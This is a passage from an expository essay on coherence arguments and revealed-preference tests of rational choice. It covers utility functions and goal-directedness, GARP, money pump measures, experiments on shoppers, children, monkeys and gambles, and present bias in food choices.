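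The argument is sound, but it covers only what follows from coherence alone, and almost everyone who predicts behaviour makes further assumptions. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments may still discourage behaviour that they permit.

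### Nobody makes the same choice twice

Yudkowsky could reply that he meant agents that may care about states (snapshots of the world at one moment) rather than whole histories. Richard Ngo (2019) finds in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* that this reply excludes too much in one way and too little in another.

Limiting goals to the state of the world at one moment excludes too much, because some ordinary goals are about histories. A writer might want someone to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot of the world can show whether she has succeeded, because records may disappear or be false. Ngo credits Shah with a second example, a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. She would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest. Ngo adds that nearly everyone follows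 some moral rules about how to act, and that these also concern more than a single moment.

A ban on cyclic preferences excludes too little if any difference makes two outcomes distinct, because nobody returns to exactly the same state. A traveller who leaves San Francisco and comes back is slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the journey. If her state before the trip (F) and her state after it (F′) are different outcomes, her round trip is not a cycle. Every real choice adds memories, so by this standard no series of choices can prove an agent incoherent.

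We usually ignore such details when judging people. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would take that as evidence of incoherence, although the second ice cream comes with a memory of refusing the first. But no theorem rules out an agent that cares enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television screen. Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk about goals instead. He later lost confidence in his definitions of coherence over states and over histories, but stood by the general point.

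For people, this conclusion seems too strong. Every science treats events that differ in some details as repeats of the same event, and we know a lot about which details people care about. The problem is more serious with an unfamiliar kind of agent, because we may have no good reason to assume that it ignores the static.

### When goals help with prediction

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses an important connection. A utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does is useless for predicting what it will do next. Fernandez compares using one to explaining an event by saying the lady down the street is a witch and did it. He therefore asks whether treating a system as an expected utility maximiser is the best way to predict it.

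"Best" can mean the least work. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much easier to ask what we would do in its position if we wanted to win. "Best" can also mean the shortest description. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot perfectly. A program that models the world, compares every twitch and picks the one with the highest utility would be longer and predict no better. So the chess program is goal-directed and the robot isn't, although both maximise some utility function.

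Shah replied that the first version proves too much. Many people who know little about computers can best understand a laptop by treating it as if it wanted something, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Another commenter pointed out that we may have to work out what a system will do before we can tell whether a utility function predicts its behavior well, and by then we no longer need the function.

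The second version depends less on the observer, but it works less well with small samples. The length of the shortest description depends on the programming language, though Fernandez notes that switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters over a long record of behaviour, but it could decide the answer over three or four choices. I still find his reply persuasive as an account of why utility functions are useful in practice, since a function that fits only past behaviour explains nothing.

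### Three cities at $50 a journey

Ngo discusses an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Yudkowsky uses a similar circle as an example of incoherence. Whether he is right depends on what the agent's utility function is allowed to take into account. Suppose the agent could have stayed put at any point and prefers more money to less.

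| What utility may depend on | Is the circle coherent? | Who else fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | Yes | Nobody |
| Money alone | No, from the first fare | Anyone who buys anything |
| The final city and the money left | No | A tourist who wanted to see the other two cities |
| The city on each day, minus fares | No | Anyone who pays to travel because she tires of a place |
| Any simple function | Perhaps | Depends on what counts as simple |

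If only money matters, the first $50 is already a waste. This restriction suits a trading firm much better than a traveller. It makes money pumps easy to detect, but it also means that paying a single fare to visit a friend counts as a waste.

If the agent cares only about its final city and its money, it would have done better to stay in San Francisco, because it would have ended up in the same city with $150 more. But an observer who stopped watching when the agent reached Berkeley would see no mistake, because the agent might think being there was worth $100.

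For the fourth restriction, suppose the agent spends a day in each city it reaches, and each city has a fixed dollar value per day. If San Francisco is worth the most, the agent should never leave, which would save it at least $150. If San Jose is worth the most, it should go there and stay, which would leave it at least $100 better off. If Berkeley is worth the most, it should stop there and save at least the last $50. The circle is therefore worse than some other plan whatever the three values are.

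Allowing only simple utility functions gives a less definite answer. A function that assigns $60 to each change of city is simple, and it makes every journey worth $10 more than the $50 fare. It also predicts that the agent will stop travelling if the fare rises to $70, and will go to Berkeley first if the road to San Jose is closed. If the agent keeps going round whatever the fare, a rule such as "go to the next city on the list" describes it better, and the utility function adds nothing.

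An agent can therefore be called coherent only with respect to a particular set of outcomes. Experimenters choose this set when they design a study. For example, they can offer only amounts of money and pay out one choice, drawn at random at the end, so that nobody gets richer between choices. But a participant who cares about something else, such as variety or looking generous, may choose incoherently with respect to the experimenter's outcomes even though her choices are coherent given what she cares about.

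## How consistent observed choices are

When economists test whether people choose consistently, they often take the outcomes to be baskets of goods and treat two baskets with the same contents as the same option. This is convenient because when someone buys a basket, an observer can use prices to work out which others she could have afforded, and so which ones she turned down.

### Two trips to the fruit stall

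Suppose a woman buys only apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs $2 and a pear $1, and she spends $9 on four apples and one pear. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends $9 on one apple and four pears. On each day, the other basket would have cost $6. On Monday she could have had Tuesday's basket with $3 left over for more fruit, so she seems to prefer Monday's basket. By the same reasoning, her choice on Tuesday suggests she prefers Tuesday's.

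The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids this. Her purchases reveal a preference for basket A over basket B if she bought A when B cost no more. They also reveal it indirectly if they reveal a preference for A over C and for C over B. GARP requires that if her purchases reveal a preference for A over B, she never bought B when A was cheaper. It allows her to buy B when the two cost the same, because she may be indifferent between them.

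In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem that links GARP to utility. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function fits it, so that each purchase was the best basket the shopper could afford according to that function. (The function must respond to more goods in some way, since a shopper who was indifferent between everything would fit any list.) Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out the inequalities that decide whether such a function exists. We look for a utility u for each basket, and for a positive number λ for each day, which is the value of an extra dollar on that day. For every pair of days s and t, they must satisfy

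uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ),

where pₜ·xₛ is what basket s would have cost at the prices on day t. In words, switching to another basket can't add more utility than the extra money it costs is worth. For the fruit, this gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. No utility function fits her purchases.

GARP tests transitivity together with two other assumptions, that the shopper's tastes stayed the same and that she would always like more fruit. If she stopped liking apples on Monday night, she fails the test. The test assumes completeness, because she has to buy something, and it can't detect violations of independence, which involve choices between lotteries.

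### How badly a shopper fails

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so economists also measure how badly a shopper fails it. One measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). We pretend that she had only a fraction of the money she spent, and ask which other baskets she could still have afforded. The CCEI is the largest fraction at which no violation remains. In the fruit example, the other basket cost $6 and her budget was $9, so we have to shrink the budgets to two-thirds, and the CCEI is 2/3.

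Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, use the amount that a trader could extract instead. Suppose a trader can shop at either day's prices. He buys four apples and a pear at Tuesday's prices for $6 and sells them to her at Monday's prices for $9. He also buys one apple and four pears at Monday's prices for $6 and sells them to her at Tuesday's for $9. He makes $6 out of the $18 that she spends, so her money pump index is 6/18, or one-third. For a cycle of any length, the index is

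Σₖ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σₖ pₖ·xₖ,

where the last basket is followed by the first.

Both measures put the waste at one-third here, but they can differ widely. Suppose apples and pears cost $1 each, and she buys three apples and one pear for $4 when one apple and three pears would have cost the same. Later, when pears cost $2, she buys one apple and three pears for $7, although her earlier basket would have cost only $5. She violates GARP, but shrinking the first budget even slightly puts the alternative basket out of reach and removes the violation, so her CCEI is 1. The trader could still make $2 out of $11, or about 18 per cent. The measures differ because the CCEI depends on the smallest proportional saving in the cycle, which is zero in this case, while the money pump index adds up all the savings.

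The money pump index can be impractical because 26 shopping periods can form more than 10²⁵ cycles. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment* that the index's mean and median are too hard to compute for large data sets.

A trader might also profit from someone who passes GARP. Suppose two fruits cost $1 each and a shopper buys one of each, then gets a pay rise and buys two of each when they cost $2. A trader who bought her second basket at the low prices and her first at the high ones, then sold her each basket at the price she paid, would make $4 on one and lose $2 on the other, for a profit of $2. Her choices are still consistent, because she had more to spend when fruit was expensive. Echenique and colleagues therefore calculate the index only for cycles that violate GARP. The 2024 paper *Money Pumps and Bounded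 Rationality* draws a related distinction, matching two notions of the money pump to two notions of utility maximisation.

### Shoppers who choose at random

Passing GARP means little if a shopper was very unlikely to fail. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker considered consumers who pick a point on their budget line at random, with every point equally likely. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) summarises his result that, on average, these consumers buy less of a good when its price rises, and that with two goods, their average purchases satisfy the weak axiom, which is GARP restricted to direct comparisons.

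At the fruit stall, buyers who each have $9 and choose at random would spend an average of $4.50 on apples. Their average basket would be 2.25 apples and 4.5 pears on Monday, and 4.5 apples and 2.25 pears on Tuesday. A shopper who wanted to maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears would buy these same baskets. The budget alone makes average demand look sensible, even though none of the buyers is trying to maximise anything.

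A single random buyer who can buy fractions of a fruit also has an eight-in-nine chance of passing. The two budget lines cross at three apples and three pears. She violates GARP only if she buys more than three apples on Monday, when she could afford at most 4.5, and more than three pears on Tuesday. Each has a probability of one-third, so the chance of both is one-ninth.

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring a test's power to catch inconsistent choices by simulating random purchases at the study's prices and budgets and counting how often they violate GARP. Power rises as more budget lines cross. It falls to zero if one budget in every pair contains the other, which can happen when incomes change a lot and prices hardly move. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, go further and make random choice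 the null hypothesis, so a shopper counts as approximately maximising utility only if the evidence rules out random buying.

### Two years of groceries

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the food purchases of 494 households at four supermarkets in an American city between 1991 and 1993. They divided the two years into 26 periods of four weeks, which gave 325 pairs of periods for each household. Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP at least once.

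The violations were mostly small. Typically two or three of the 325 pairs conflicted, and the index was around 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly bill of $213. By the CCEI, a more lenient measure, households wasted 2 or 3 per cent of their spending. Older, poorer and less educated households tended to have larger violations.

Some of these violations may come from errors in the price records. The researchers used shelf prices, but shoppers paid a different price for 14 per cent of purchases, mainly because of coupons. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors as large as the variation in coupon discounts, no violation was large enough to reject consistency. They could reject it in about 5 per cent of cases only when they assumed errors a fifth as large. These results are fairly reassuring, but the test is lenient by design and assumes that an extra dollar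 is worth the same to a household in every period.

Surprisingly, real households were much less consistent than simulated ones that bought at random. When the researchers divided each household's actual spending at random among the products, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP. This is probably because a random split over many brands produces much the same mixed basket every month, so the household can afford its low-spending basket in a high-spending month, but not the other way round. A real household buys fewer brands and changes them more, so its baskets have more chances to conflict.

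Echenique and colleagues conclude that random buying is a poor benchmark for irrationality because it can come very close to rational behaviour. This is a fair point, but their result also makes it hard to attribute shoppers' orderly spending to the way they think. The best evidence in these data that choices are nearly consistent is the small size of the violations rather than their number.

### Children, Dutch adults and monkeys

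Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by choosing budget lines that cross often and asking people to make all their choices in one sitting. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, gave schoolchildren and undergraduates in Oregon 11 lists of options, where each option combined bags of potato chips with boxes of juice. The participants circled their favourite option on each list and received their choice from one list at the end.

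| Group | Average violations | Average CCEI | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 second graders, about 7 years old | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| 42 sixth graders, about 11 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| 55 undergraduates, about 21 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Simulated random choices | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

The simulation picked options in proportion to how often the participants had chosen them. Even the youngest children were much more consistent than the simulation, and the 11-year-olds were about as consistent as the students. Sixth graders with higher mathematics scores were not significantly more consistent. The random choices also show that CCEI scores near zero are unlikely in practice, so a score of 0.75 may not be evidence of consistency.

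Harbaugh and colleagues first tried to use economics graduate students and faculty as the adult comparison group. Many of them chose only chips or only juice whenever they could, because they knew this would satisfy GARP. They admitted that they cared more about avoiding embarrassment than about getting the snacks they liked. They are a rare case of people who chose coherently because they knew the coherence rules, even though this meant giving up some of the snacks they wanted.

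Violation rates vary widely in other student experiments. Harbaugh and colleagues report that only 9 per cent of James Andreoni and John Miller's 142 students violated GARP when deciding how to share money over eight budgets. In Reinhard Sippel's experiment, with eight goods and ten budgets, 24 of 42 students violated it. Harder choices and more goods give people more chances to contradict themselves.

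In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), 1,182 adults from the Dutch public divided points between two accounts along each of 25 budget lines. Each account had an equal chance of being the one that paid out, and each participant received the money from one randomly chosen round. The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the violations. People with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points above those with low incomes, and younger people scored 5.1 points above older ones. In an earlier laboratory version with 50 budget lines, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954.

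Consistent choices can still be mistakes. Someone who puts every point in the first account, whatever the prices, passes GARP perfectly. Yet both accounts are equally likely to pay, so she should never put more points in the one where points cost more. Putting them in the cheaper account would give her the same chance of a larger payment. To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts exchanged, and tested the combined data. The average score fell to 0.733.

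Among households where the person in charge of the finances had taken part, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. The relationship changed little when the researchers controlled for past income and other likely explanations. They interpret the score as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. That seems plausible, since the experiment used no real-world financial choices, but the estimate is imprecise and the researchers did not test whether changing people's consistency would change their savings. The link also doesn't suggest that traders took money from the less consistent households, since people who were careless in the experiment may simply be careless with financial decisions such as mortgages.

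In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to exchange metal discs for food. They gave each of three monkeys 12 discs to spend on apples and another treat, then halved the price of apples and cut the budget to nine or ten discs. They chose the smaller budget so that each monkey could just about afford what it had bought before. All three monkeys bought more apples, and their choices satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

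This test was easy to pass because it involved only one price change. One of the three monkeys spent about half its discs on apples before and after the change, as it might have done if it had ignored the price. Chen and colleagues point this out, citing Becker. The other two shifted their spending towards apples, which is better evidence that they noticed the change.

The monkeys were less consistent when only the presentation differed. Two experimenters each gave one or two pieces of apple with equal chances. One showed a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed two and sometimes took one away. The five monkeys in this experiment chose the first experimenter in 71 per cent of trades. If they cared only about how much apple they received, they had no reason to prefer either experimenter, though a monkey might reasonably dislike watching someone remove its food.

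### Cycles among gambles

Shopping data can test transitivity only in combination with other assumptions, but psychologists have tested it more directly by asking people to choose between pairs of gambles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky used five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. The shaded part of a disc showed each gamble's chance of winning, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay.

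Tversky used a series of gambles in which each had a smaller prize but a better chance of winning than the one before. He expected people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, overlooking the small difference in chance as a coffee drinker might overlook one lump of sugar but notice two. When the gambles were far apart, he expected them to choose the better chance. Someone who did this would prefer each gamble to the next but the last to the first. From 18 students, Tversky selected eight who had seemed prone to this in a first session, then showed them each pair 20 times. For most of the eight, the gambles they chose more often in each pair formed the predicted cycle.

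People often choose differently when offered the same pair again, so Tversky had to decide what counted as a preference. He used weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected to this test in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Suppose a woman's ranking of three gambles changes with her mood. On a third of days she ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, on another third B, C, A, and on the rest C, A, B. She will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and C over A equally often. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her ranking is transitive every day.

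Regenwetter and colleagues therefore asked whether any mixture of transitive rankings could produce the observed choices. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under any mixture, the proportions of choices matching each statement sum to at most 2. They would sum to 3 for someone who always chose in that cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the supposed cycles were compatible with transitive but variable preferences.

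Later experiments mostly support them, with some exceptions. Michael Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez (2007) gave larger groups gambles like Tversky's and found that few people repeated a cycle reliably. But in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (2018), David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna found cycles with gambles designed so that each would probably pay more than the next. For example, suppose A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, each with equal chances. If the payments are drawn independently, A has a five-in-nine chance of paying more than B, as B does against C and C does against A. Anyone who picks the likelier winner from each pair will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

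Someone whose preferences vary over time can have transitive preferences at each moment and still lose money through a series of trades. The woman with changing moods might pay a cent to swap B for A today, another to swap A for C tomorrow, and a third to get B back the day after. A trader who wants to profit from her has to wait for the right mood and can't be certain when it will come.

### Certain prizes and long odds

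Independence has a worse record than transitivity, at least in the best-known experiments. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the first in 1953, with imaginary prizes of hundreds of millions of francs. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Tversky used smaller imaginary prizes, in Israeli pounds, at a time when 3,000 pounds was about a month's income for a typical family. They asked students two questions:

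- Would you prefer 2,400 for certain, or a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing?
- Would you prefer a 34 per cent chance of 2,400, or a 33 per cent chance of 2,500?

On the first question, 82 per cent took the certain 2,400, and on the second, 83 per cent took the chance of 2,500. But the second question is the first with a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 removed from both options. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the usual answer to the first question implies that u(2,400) is greater than 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), so 0.34u(2,400) is greater than 0.33u(2,500). The usual answer to the second question implies the reverse.

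Another pair of questions used the same prizes as the earlier weak money pump example, 3,000 and 4,000. Of these students, 80 per cent preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect because the second question divides both chances of winning by four.

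These patterns depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the questions. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies. They found that the Allais pattern is likely when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter states the chances directly instead of describing a lottery in stages. The pattern tends to reverse when the risky option divides its probability equally between the top prize and the lowest one. The reversed pattern also violates independence, but it counts against the popular explanation that people overvalue certainty. In *How Common Is the Common-Ratio Effect?* (2023), they reviewed 39 articles and found that the common-ratio effect depends on experimental design in a similar way.

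Noise may account for part of the common-ratio effect too. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so a small lapse of attention is more likely to change the choice. People who mildly prefer the safe option will choose it less often in the second pair, even if their preferences satisfy independence. Fewer than half of Kahneman and Tversky's students chose the safe option in that pair. Noise couldn't produce this result if everyone had the same preference, but it could if those who prefer the risky option feel more strongly than those who prefer the safe one.

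Christina McGranaghan, Kirby Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people online for the values at which they would be indifferent between options, instead of asking them to choose. They found no systematic common-ratio preference, although the usual effect could appear when the same people made choices. This seriously challenges the textbook account. Independence still fails in many experiments, often in a predictable direction, but we can't assume that ordinary people have stable preferences that fit the Allais pattern.

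### How much a trader could take

The amount at risk varies more between these cases than the frequency of violations does. The supermarket households could have lost about 6 per cent of their food spending, but only to a trader who could buy at one month's prices and sell at another's, and most food would spoil before it could be resold.

With Tversky's gambles, a trader could lead a student in four steps from an 11/24 chance of $4.00 to a 7/24 chance of $5.00, lowering her average winnings from about $1.83 to $1.46. He could then charge her to return to the first gamble. Even if he charged the full difference, he would make only about 37 cents a round. He would also have to find a student whose choices reliably formed a cycle.

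The common-ratio effect could cost more. We can't work out how much from the choices alone, because we can know which lottery someone prefers without knowing what they would pay to swap. For a rough figure, we can use the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to a typical participant's valuations in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). Under that formula, an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth about $2,270, a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 about $870 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 about $740.

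In the weak money pump, someone with these values would pay up to $130 for the first swap and, if she won the draw, up to $730 to reverse it. She would lose at least $130 on a ticket that pays $750 on average. That is a far larger share than the households risked, but close to the most a trader could hope for. To get that much, he would need to know her values almost exactly, and she would have to judge each swap without thinking about the next.

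## Diets and other standing rules: consistency over time

A woman's choices on Monday and Tuesday can obey every rule discussed so far within each day, yet she may still lose money because on Tuesday she undoes what she arranged on Monday. She then breaks the rule of consistency over time. If she prefers one plan to another for a certain day, she should still prefer it when the day comes, unless she has learned something in between.

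### Cake for lunch

Suppose she is on a diet. A slice of cake gives her pleasure worth 5 when she eats it and costs her 7 the next day, while salad is worth 0 on both days. She also has a present bias of 0.6, meaning that she multiplies everything that is not happening today by 0.6. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, use a formula of this kind to explain why people plan to eat fruit and end up with chocolate:

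U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Here u₀ is utility today, u₁ is utility tomorrow, and so on. The parameter β is present bias, and δ is ordinary impatience, whose effect grows with each day of delay. We can ignore δ by setting it to 1.

On Monday, both the pleasure and the harm of Tuesday's cake are in the future. The cake is worth 0.6 × (5 − 7) = −1.2, so she plans to have salad. At lunch on Tuesday, the pleasure is immediate and only the harm is in the future, which raises the cake's value to 5 − 0.6 × 7 = 0.8, so she eats it.

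Impatience alone would not cause this. If she had no present bias but multiplied all values by 0.6 for each day of delay, the cake would still be worth 0.8 on Tuesday, and on Monday it would be worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. She would plan on Monday to eat the cake and then eat it on Tuesday. Discounting at a constant rate makes a plan worth less when she considers it earlier, but can't turn it from good to bad.

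Now suppose her canteen serves cake to anyone who did not order a salad the day before. On Monday it charges her a fee worth 0.5 to order the salad, and she pays because avoiding the cake is worth 1.2 to her. On Tuesday it offers to swap the salad for cake for another 0.5, and she pays again because the cake is now worth 0.8 to her. She has paid two fees for the lunch she would have had without paying either. The canteen could charge her almost 2 in total, and it can repeat this every day.

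This works only if she is naive about her own choices. If she knew she would swap, she would not pay for the order. She would pay up to 1.2 for an order the canteen refused to change, but then she would get the salad.

### Each slice as a precedent

People on diets often resist cake without any help from the canteen. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that they do it by treating each choice as a precedent. If the woman believes that eating cake today means eating it next time too, she is choosing between two slices and none, though her present bias is as strong as ever. Today's slice is worth 0.8 and the next one −1.2, a total of −0.4, so she has the salad.

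Monterosso and Ainslie, in *The behavioral economics of will in recovery from addiction*, call this choice bundling. They start from hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly after that. In a simple version, we divide a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. A reward of 6 today beats one of 10 tomorrow, which is worth 5 today. But suppose the same choice comes up every week and she decides all seven weeks at once. The seven smaller rewards are together worth about 7.94 today and the seven larger ones about 8.00, so she waits for the larger ones.

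Ainslie notes that many people doubt hyperbolic discounting can be basic, because constant discount rates describe a great deal of economic behaviour well. He answers that people who choose for whole classes of occasions can look as if they discount at a constant rate. If he is right, an observer who sees someone keep to her plans year after year can't infer that her preferences are consistent over time, because she may just be following good rules.

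She will remember whether she ate cake today, and the memory will affect whether she thinks refusing is worth the trouble next week. Without that effect, refusing today would gain her nothing, and she would be fooling herself to think it did. Suppose eating today raises the chance that she eats next week by p. The cake is then worth 0.8 − 1.2p, so she refuses it if p is more than two-thirds.

A rule of this kind depends on her confidence in it. If she thinks today's lunch has no effect on the next one, p is zero and she eats the cake. A single slip can therefore do a lot of damage. Someone with consistent preferences who ate a slice by mistake would go back to salad the next day, but a dieter who relies on a rule may decide that it no longer holds and eat cake all week.

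### Deposits and resolve

She could instead have a friend hold her to the plan, by leaving a deposit that the friend keeps if she eats cake. If she loses the deposit immediately, any amount worth more than 0.8 will stop her. If she loses it the next day, she discounts that loss too, so the deposit has to be worth more than 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. On Monday she is willing to leave either amount because she expects to get it back.

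The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). On his account, the woman eats the salad because she does better over time as someone who carries out her plans. She needs no deposit and doesn't have to believe that one slice will lead to another.

On most days, all three women would eat the same lunch, but their choices could differ on the last day of a diet with a fixed end. The woman who relies on precedents has no later lunches to protect, so she eats the cake. The resolute woman still refuses it, and so does the woman with a deposit, provided her friend still has the money. The first woman's rule may fail even earlier if she sees the last day coming. She knows she will eat cake that day whatever she does before then, so refusing it the day before protects nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. This is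 a reason to give up cake for good rather than until a fixed date.

### What a rule costs

At her sister's wedding, the cake is worth 8 to her and its later harm is still 7. Even the day before, she would judge it worth eating, at 0.6 × (8 − 7) = 0.6. On the day, its net value is 8 − 4.2 = 3.8. But if she thinks that one slice would lead to four ordinary slices over the following weeks, each a net loss of 1.2, the total is 3.8 − 4 × 1.2 = −1.0, and she refuses it. By following the rule, she misses something that she wanted both in advance and at the time.

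A rule also stops her from trading pleasure against health at a constant rate. Suppose her diet forbids sweet things but allows cheese. She turns down a biscuit that would give her 2 units of pleasure and reduce her health by 1 unit, then eats cheese that gives her 2 units of pleasure and reduces her health by 3. Refusing the biscuit implies that a unit of health is worth at least 2 units of pleasure to her, while eating the cheese implies that it is worth at most two-thirds of a unit. No single rate fits both choices, and her plan is dominated, because eating the biscuit instead of the cheese would have given her the same pleasure for a third of the harm.

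So the rule keeps her choices consistent from day to day but makes her choices between foods inconsistent. We could remove that inconsistency by counting "breaking my diet" as part of the outcome, but as with Maurice and his evening at home, we would need some evidence that this matters to her besides the choices we are trying to explain.

She could write exceptions into the rule, such as weddings, but every exception gives her practice in finding the next one. If she can persuade herself that a colleague's birthday is a special case, or that carrot cake doesn't count, then eating today's slice is little evidence of what she will do at ordinary lunches. In that case p falls below two-thirds, and she eats the cake while telling herself she has kept the rule. "No cake" is a crude rule, but she can tell when she has broken it. "Not too much cake" would allow better choices if she could be trusted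 to apply it, but she would then hardly need a rule.

### Changing one's mind about food

The simplest evidence for present bias comes from questions about money. *Behavioral Theories II*, a book chapter that is sceptical of behavioural economics, reports a 1995 study by Keren and Roelofsma. Offered $175 now or $192 in four weeks, 82 per cent of participants chose the $175. When the experimenters delayed both payments by 26 weeks, only 37 per cent chose the $175.

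These answers do not show anyone abandoning a plan, and the chapter explains that people may give them because they know whether they are short of money today but not whether they will be in six months. But someone who is uncertain about her future needs should want to keep her options open, so the better evidence for a conflict between present and future preferences is that some people choose to give options up.

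The chapter also reports a result that the formula above cannot explain. When the payments had only a 50 per cent chance of arriving, 39 per cent of people chose the earlier payment when it was immediate and 33 per cent when it was 26 weeks away. Halving each payment's chance of arriving should halve its value and leave the choice unchanged, but it removed most of the present bias. Having something now may appeal partly because it is certain.

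Read and van Leeuwen offered each of 200 employees at banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later. The choices were apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and a kind of coated nut. When the researchers came back, they unexpectedly let people choose again from the full range. Some people felt they ought to take what they had ordered, and the researchers told them they didn't have to.

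In the first week, 99 people chose fruit. About 70 of them switched to an unhealthy snack when it was in front of them, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. If the switching had been mostly due to passing whims or new information, more people would have switched to fruit.

Hunger also affected what people chose. Those who both ordered and received their snack just after lunch chose fruit 74 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for those who did both late in the afternoon. But misjudging future hunger can't explain the switching, because people in these two groups also switched, and they could expect to be about as hungry on the second day as on the first.

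Read and van Leeuwen also suggest that people partly stick to their plans, which would explain why they are fairly consistent over time even though their desires are not. Their data support this only weakly. Of the 100 people who made their first choice just after lunch, about 21 ended up with fruit, compared with about 13 of the 100 who made it when hungry. The gap could easily be due to chance, and the researchers looked for the effect only after seeing the results.

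### Who wants to be bound

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, let people commit to their plans. At grocery shops in poor districts of Chicago and Los Angeles, 389 customers joined a free delivery programme without knowing that it was an experiment. Each had $10 to spend on foods from a list of 20, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the delivery person brought the order along with other foods from the list, and made a surprise offer to swap up to four items.

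Before anyone had offered them a way to commit, 46 per cent of the customers changed an order at least once. Many of the changes had nothing to do with temptation. Of the 203 changed orders, 91 kept the same balance of fruit and vegetables to snacks. The share of fruit and vegetables fell in 96 of the other 112. The average ten-item order lost only about a fifth of one fruit or vegetable item. This effect was much smaller than the one in Amsterdam, perhaps because a basket for the week tempts people less than a single snack they are about to eat.

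For a later delivery, the researchers asked customers whether they wanted the chance to make swaps again or preferred to commit to their order. Committing was free, and 53 per cent did so. But people who had changed their orders before were less likely to commit than those who had not (44 per cent against 60 per cent). In Chicago, only 18 of the 82 customers who had made a swap at the first delivery committed. Offering commitment had no detectable effect on the food people ended up with.

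Sadoff and colleagues conclude that the people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. They cite laboratory work in which people seemed to understand less than a quarter of their own self-control problems. The same figures also have a less gloomy reading. People who swapped may have been glad they did, and people who never want to swap lose nothing by giving up the option. They might give it up to save the delivery person trouble, so the researchers changed the wording in Los Angeles to make clear that swaps were no trouble.

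To judge whether the swaps were mistakes, the researchers estimated how much each person valued features such as being a fruit, using only foods that the person had treated the same way both times. By that measure, half of the customers who changed their orders made themselves worse off. The estimate relies on a model of taste that leaves out, for instance, a liking for variety, but it is a useful warning against always trusting the earlier plan.

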